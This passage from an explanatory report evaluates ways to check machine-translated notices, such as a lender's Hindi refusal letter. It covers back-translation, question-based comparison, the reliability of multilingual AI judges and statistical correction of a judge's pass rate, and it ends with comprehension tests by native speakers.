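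On the dangerous translations, the result was the other way round. The table shows how many physicians correctly withheld some of them.

| Sentence | Risk to the patient | With back-translation | With a quality label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
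| Advice to drink fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A warning not to drink or drive on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The software's labels were often wrong about these sentences. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate or greater risk, two got the best label and only two got the worst. The software estimates general quality, so one bad instruction may barely lower the score of an otherwise good sentence.

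Some of back-translation's success may have come from general distrust, since a physician who withheld every translation would catch every error. The group with quality labels did better on the adequate translations, and physicians had less confidence in back-translation as a clinical tool (1.6 out of 5, against 2.6 for the labels). Nearly half of the test translations were inadequate because the researchers chose difficult sentences, whereas an earlier study they cite found potentially harmful errors in 8% of Chinese sentences. In an office where most translations are correct, suspicious staff would send many good notices for review, though that is still better than sending an applicant the wrong deadline.

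### Asking questions of both texts

Comparing two long English texts by eye is tedious, and a reader can easily miss a lost "not". Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, automated the comparison in four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts in the English source, and a second program discards any that the source contradicts.
2. A language model writes questions about the remaining facts.
3. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
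4. Software measures how similar the two answers are and averages the results.

With *N* questions, and *D* for the similarity of two answers, the score is

AskQE = (1/*N*) × Σ *D*(answer from source, answer from back-translation).

Ki and colleagues first added errors to correct translations of COVID-19 information in five languages, including Hindi. The score, measured by shared words, averaged 0.815 after spelling mistakes and 0.496 after changes of meaning. The gap was much smaller for real errors in medical translations, where the score was 0.736 for sentences with only neutral errors and 0.688 for those with critical ones. A lender therefore could not judge a single sentence by its score.

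AskQE was also tested in simulated decisions to accept or reject each translation, which were compared with professional translators' error ratings. Its decisions agreed with the professionals' ratings 76% of the time, compared with 69% for a score that simply compared the source with the back-translation and 64% for a standard quality estimation system.

Counting shared words is a poor way to compare answers about a debt limit. The measure, called *F*1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers, the same form as span agreement.

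If the source gives "must not exceed 43%" and the back-translation gives "must exceed 43%", they share three words, so *F*1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or 0.86. If the back-translation gives "no more than 43%", which means the same as the source, *F*1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 4), or 0.25. A lender would do better to write fixed questions with short answers, such as "Must the payments be above or below 43%?", and investigate every mismatch. Investigating every mismatch with the automatic questions would cause many false alarms. Agreement with the professionals was only 42% with a threshold of one mismatched answer, compared with 74% with a threshold of five.

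No person made any of those decisions, but the same researchers then ran an experiment with people. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether translated COVID-19 advice was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each participant received one of four aids.

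| Aid | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with both answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |

The difference between the top two aids could be due to chance. The written assessment misled people most often, yet they rated it just as helpful as the two better aids. Even with the questions, people made the wrong decision almost a quarter of the time. They were generally better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones.

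### What these aids would find in Meena's notice

Meena's English notice reads, "Your debt payments are 46% of your income. They must not exceed 43%." A correct Hindi version of the second sentence ends "43% se adhik nahin honi chahiye", in which "nahin" means "not". The table shows five things that could go wrong.

| Fault | Back-translation | Answers to "above or below 43%?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
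| The Hindi lacks "nahin", and the program translates it literally | "must exceed 43%" | Differ, so staff find the error |
| The Hindi lacks "nahin", but the program writes what lenders usually say | "must not exceed 43%" | Match, so staff miss it |
| The Hindi is correct, but the program drops the "not" on the way back | "must exceed 43%" | Differ, a false alarm |
| The Hindi is correct but too formal for Meena | "must not exceed 43%" | Match |
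| The Hindi is correct, but the lender really refused her for mixing languages | "must not exceed 43%" | Match |

In the second row, back-translation hides the error by repairing it. Quality estimation avoids this problem because it evaluates the Hindi directly, but it might still score the sentence well because only one word is missing.

Translating an explanation back into English can also hide a mistranslated word. If the lender used the standard phrase "excessive obligations in relation to income", a program might translate "obligations" as "dayitva". Accountants use this word for debts, but many readers would take it to mean duties or responsibilities, and Meena may conclude that the lender objected to her supporting her parents. The word still comes back into English as "obligations". *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on manuals for farm machinery, mentions a similar case from early research,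 in which "tit for tat" was translated badly but came back into English as the original phrase.

Ki and colleagues assume that a good translation system is unlikely to mask errors in this way and will at worst add new ones. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* offers some support for this, reporting that stronger models often preserved an awkward intermediate translation instead of improving it because they followed the instruction to translate faithfully. But that observation comes from reading selected examples, and a model may be more likely to correct a nonsensical debt limit than a clumsy phrase. A lender can lower the risk by using a different system for the back-translation, giving it one sentence at a time, and telling it to translate literally even where the text makes no sense.

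Back-translation is more dependable for choosing a translation system than for approving one letter. *INVAR-Agri* summarises earlier work in which scores based on meaning matched human ratings well for whole systems but only weakly for single sentences. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared more than 50 models by having them translate English into 29 languages and back. Three other models then compared each result with the original, working only in English. Scores were much lower for languages with little text on the web, though newer models were narrowing the gap.

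An office whose only reader of the language is available a few hours a week can also use back-translation to choose what that person checks. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Reviewing the 20% of translations that lost the most in back-translation would have found 67% of the major errors. A method without back-translation found 71%, mostly the same errors. The sample contained extra high-risk passages, which made the task easier, and the review would still have missed about a third of the major errors.

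### Model judges in different languages

A lender could instead use a model to check whether the English and Hindi notices match. This takes seconds, but the model may not be good enough at Hindi to detect an error.

Early results were discouraging. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models correct answers to the same tasks in different languages, covering 25 languages in total, and asked whether the answers were correct. The verdicts varied with the language, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Kappa understates the judges' consistency here, because it can be low even when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers on a reading test but had a kappa of 0.14. The experiment also included no wrong answers, so it could not show how often a judge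 accepts one, which matters more to a refused applicant.

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) included wrong answers and used newer models. The researchers paired each of 311 exam questions with one right and one wrong answer and presented both in 23 languages. GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time. Jev, the commercial model that gives probabilities, did so 93.4% of the time, and Qwen3.8-27B did so 85.7% of the time.

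Jev's agreement with its English verdicts fell to 77.5% in Yoruba but stayed at 96.8% in Albanian, which the researchers also classify as low-resource. Across the low-resource languages, Jev accepted about one in six of the wrong answers after rejecting them in English. GPT-6.1 did so for about one in fifty. Qwen tended to make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers.

A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. Liu and colleagues also ran a test closer to checking a notice, in which the judges decided whether a set of source passages supported each sentence of an answer. Averaged over supported and unsupported sentences in five languages, GPT-6.1 was right 73.5% of the time, Qwen 74.1% and Jev 69.0%, where guessing would give 50%. They call this property faithfulness, but it means only that a sentence agrees with its source, which could itself give a false reason.

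Three other studies compared judges with native speakers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to assess whether models had declined requests in five Indian languages. *WAXAL* (2026), on African speech, had Gemini 3.1 Pro score how well automatic transcripts preserved the meaning of the originals. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) used judges to grade text in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia.

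| Language | What the judge assessed | Agreement with speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | Whether a reply declined a request | Kappa 0.91 |
| Telugu | Whether a reply declined a request | Kappa 0.56 |
| Akan | Whether a transcript kept the meaning | Correlation 0.74 |
| Amharic | Whether a transcript kept the meaning | Correlation 0.68 |
| Bashkir | Grammar | Correlation 0.46 |
| Bashkir | Correctness of the language | Correlation 0.16, possibly chance |

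Judges seem better at simple decisions about content than at assessing the language itself, although the rows are not strictly comparable because kappa and correlation are different measures. Burkert and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked models whether sentences contained grammatical errors. The best model's answers correlated at only 0.36 with the truth, and models tended to accept faulty sentences. Linguists had selected those sentences because they fooled other models, so ordinary errors should be easier to find.

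The Telugu result also shows why a second model can't replace a speaker. A second model judge agreed closely with the first in every language, with a kappa of at least 0.86, but the Telugu speaker often disagreed with the first judge. Of the speaker's 68 disagreements, 46 came from four requests, so the judge may have misread a few cases rather than being bad at Telugu in general. Each language also had only one reviewer, who could see the judge's label, which may have raised the agreement in Hindi.

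Running the same judge several times is no better as a check. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-written stories in African languages. Its categories agreed about 88% of the time between runs. But the overlap between the passages it marked and those people marked scored only 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in Xhosa, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A lender cannot correct for this by deducting a few points for low-resource languages, because AI judges are too generous in some cases and too harsh in others. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges gave the same content higher scores in languages with less training data, and that the share they accepted differed by up to 43% between languages. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), however, GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers did to teaching material in ten African languages. Small models can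 also have other faults. *BabelJudge* (2026) found that padding an answer with redundant text misled Qwen2.5-7B more than three times as often in Hindi as in English. When the order of two Swahili answers was swapped, the model chose the same answer only 48% of the time.

If a supplier says that people have validated its judge, a lender should ask in which languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource judging and found that 23 had compared their judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. One of the 23 used a judge in five languages but checked it against people only in English, where a check was least needed.

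### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A lender can use an imperfect judge to estimate how many of its notices are correct if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of correct notices that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of wrong notices that it fails. The observed pass rate includes correct notices that pass and wrong ones that slip through:

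observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges. Speakers of the language grade a small sample of notices, and the lender compares their grades with the judge's to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

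Suppose the judge passes 800 of 1,000 notices in each of two languages, and speakers have graded 100 correct and 100 wrong notices in each. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Language the judge knows well | Language it knows badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Corrected rate | 0.70 / 0.85 = 82% | 0.20 / 0.30 = 67% |
| Wrong notices among the 800 that passed | About 18 | 200 |
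| 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate | 77% to 88% | 48% to 85% |

Two languages can therefore have the same 80% pass rate but very different results. In the second language, 600 of the roughly 667 correct notices pass, and so do 200 of the roughly 333 wrong ones. The correction estimates how many passed notices are wrong but does not identify which ones.

The confidence intervals allow for sampling error in both the judged notices and the graded ones. If *p* is the observed pass rate among *n* notices, *θ* the corrected rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity estimated from *m*₁ correct notices and *q*₀ the specificity estimated from *m*₀ wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

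√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, and Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples. The divisor is 0.85 in the first language and 0.30 in the second, so dividing by it makes the same sampling error almost three times as large in the second language as in the first. If the judge were no better than chance, the divisor would be zero and no correction would be possible.

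Here, the lender may be better off without the judge. If the speakers had graded 200 notices chosen at random, the interval in the second language would have been 60% to 73%, far narrower than the judge's. In the first language, it would have been about the same as the judge's. The judge becomes more useful when a lender can keep using the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity, for example to monitor thousands of new notices each month. Lee and colleagues also suggest dividing the graded sample unequally between correct and wrong notices, which narrows the interval a little without grading more notices.

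The lender must not reuse the estimates where they no longer apply. With the first language's values, it would also report 82% for the second language and miss about 157 wrong notices per 1,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns about sharing one graded sample between different models. A new translation program may also make new kinds of errors that are harder for the judge to detect.

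Finding 100 wrong notices may be difficult in a language where most are correct. Staff could plant errors in good translations, but a planted error such as a missing "nahin" may be easier to detect than a natural one, which would make the specificity look too high. The correction also treats the speakers' grades as the truth, although they are imperfect. When Ki and colleagues asked five bilingual people to decide which Spanish translations were safe to share, the five agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.45.

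### Checks that need no reader

An auditor needs hardly any knowledge of the applicant's language to test whether a notice gives the real reasons. One test is to rerun Meena's application with lower payments and count the approvals. Meena wrote the payment in words, "teis sau", so someone who knows Hindi has to supply the replacement, but that takes a minute and no knowledge of lending. Another test uses paired applications that differ only in language, which bilingual people have to write, but anyone can count the decisions.

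Staff at a lender that applies a fixed limit have even less to do. They can recalculate the ratio from the recorded figures and check that it exceeds the limit. They would still need someone who speaks the language or dialect to tell them whether the system had mistaken "teis" for "tees".

Software can also check that every amount, percentage and date appears in both the Hindi and English notices, and that each standard sentence is identical to the version translators approved. These checks would catch a limit of $2,510 in place of $2,150, or a "nahin" missing from a stored sentence. They would not catch a missing "nahin" in a sentence that a model wrote for Meena alone, which is a good reason to have few such sentences.

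It makes sense to check the reasons before checking the translation. If the English draft attributes the decision to Meena's income when it was based on her debts, a perfect Hindi translation will make the false reason easier for her to believe.

### Checks that need speakers but not experts

The lender can test whether Meena would understand the notice by showing it to people like her. They should see only the Hindi, and they need not be translators or know anything about credit. The lender can ask them to predict whether different facts would have changed the decision ("Would the lender have approved the loan with payments of $2,400? With $2,100?") and to restate what the applicant can do next and by when. Staff who read only English can mark the answers if they are amounts, dates, or yes or no, but a Hindi speaker has to check the translated questions once.

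The predictions are especially useful because the lender can check them against what its system does. The table uses payments of $2,100, or 42% of Meena's income.

| Reader of the Hindi predicts | English notice implies | System decides | Likely fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Approval | Approval | None found |
| Refusal | Approval | Approval | The translation, or wording that is hard to follow |
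| Approval | Approval | Refusal | The English gives a wrong or incomplete reason |

Readers, like programs, can correct errors in a translation. If the Hindi tells them that payments "must exceed 43%" and that the lender refused payments of 46%, many will realise that a word is missing and answer correctly. Others will be confused, but the correct answers will hide part of the problem from the lender. Most people also know that lenders prefer lower debts, so they could predict the approval without reading the notice. Asking for the exact limit or the appeal deadline avoids this, because those are hard to guess. A comparison group that answers the questions without seeing the notice would show how much people already assume.

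Asking recipients whether they understood is not enough. Mehandru and colleagues cite research showing that complicated discharge plans and limited health literacy can lead people to overestimate their understanding. Some physicians therefore ask patients to explain the instructions in their own words, a technique called teach-back.

Researchers have used comprehension questions to evaluate machine translation since the 1990s. Ki and colleagues describe an English-Czech study in which readers' accuracy on yes-or-no questions depended on which system produced the translation, and a Polish-English study in which readers answered fewer questions correctly when translations had more errors. These studies support the method, but they compared translation systems and did not involve decisions about the readers. No published study appears to have given refused applicants a machine-translated notice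 and tested whether they could predict a changed decision or explain their next step. Ki and colleagues tested only the people sending a translation and identified its recipients as an important group for future research.

A lender can run such a test cheaply on its standard sentences, but a few volunteers prove little. If 20 readers all answer correctly, as many as 14% of similar readers could still misunderstand the notice. If 60 readers all answer correctly, that upper limit falls to about 5%. These figures assume that the volunteers resemble the applicants, so university students who read formal Hindi every day would be poor testers of a notice to someone who uses English words such as "EMI" and "salary".
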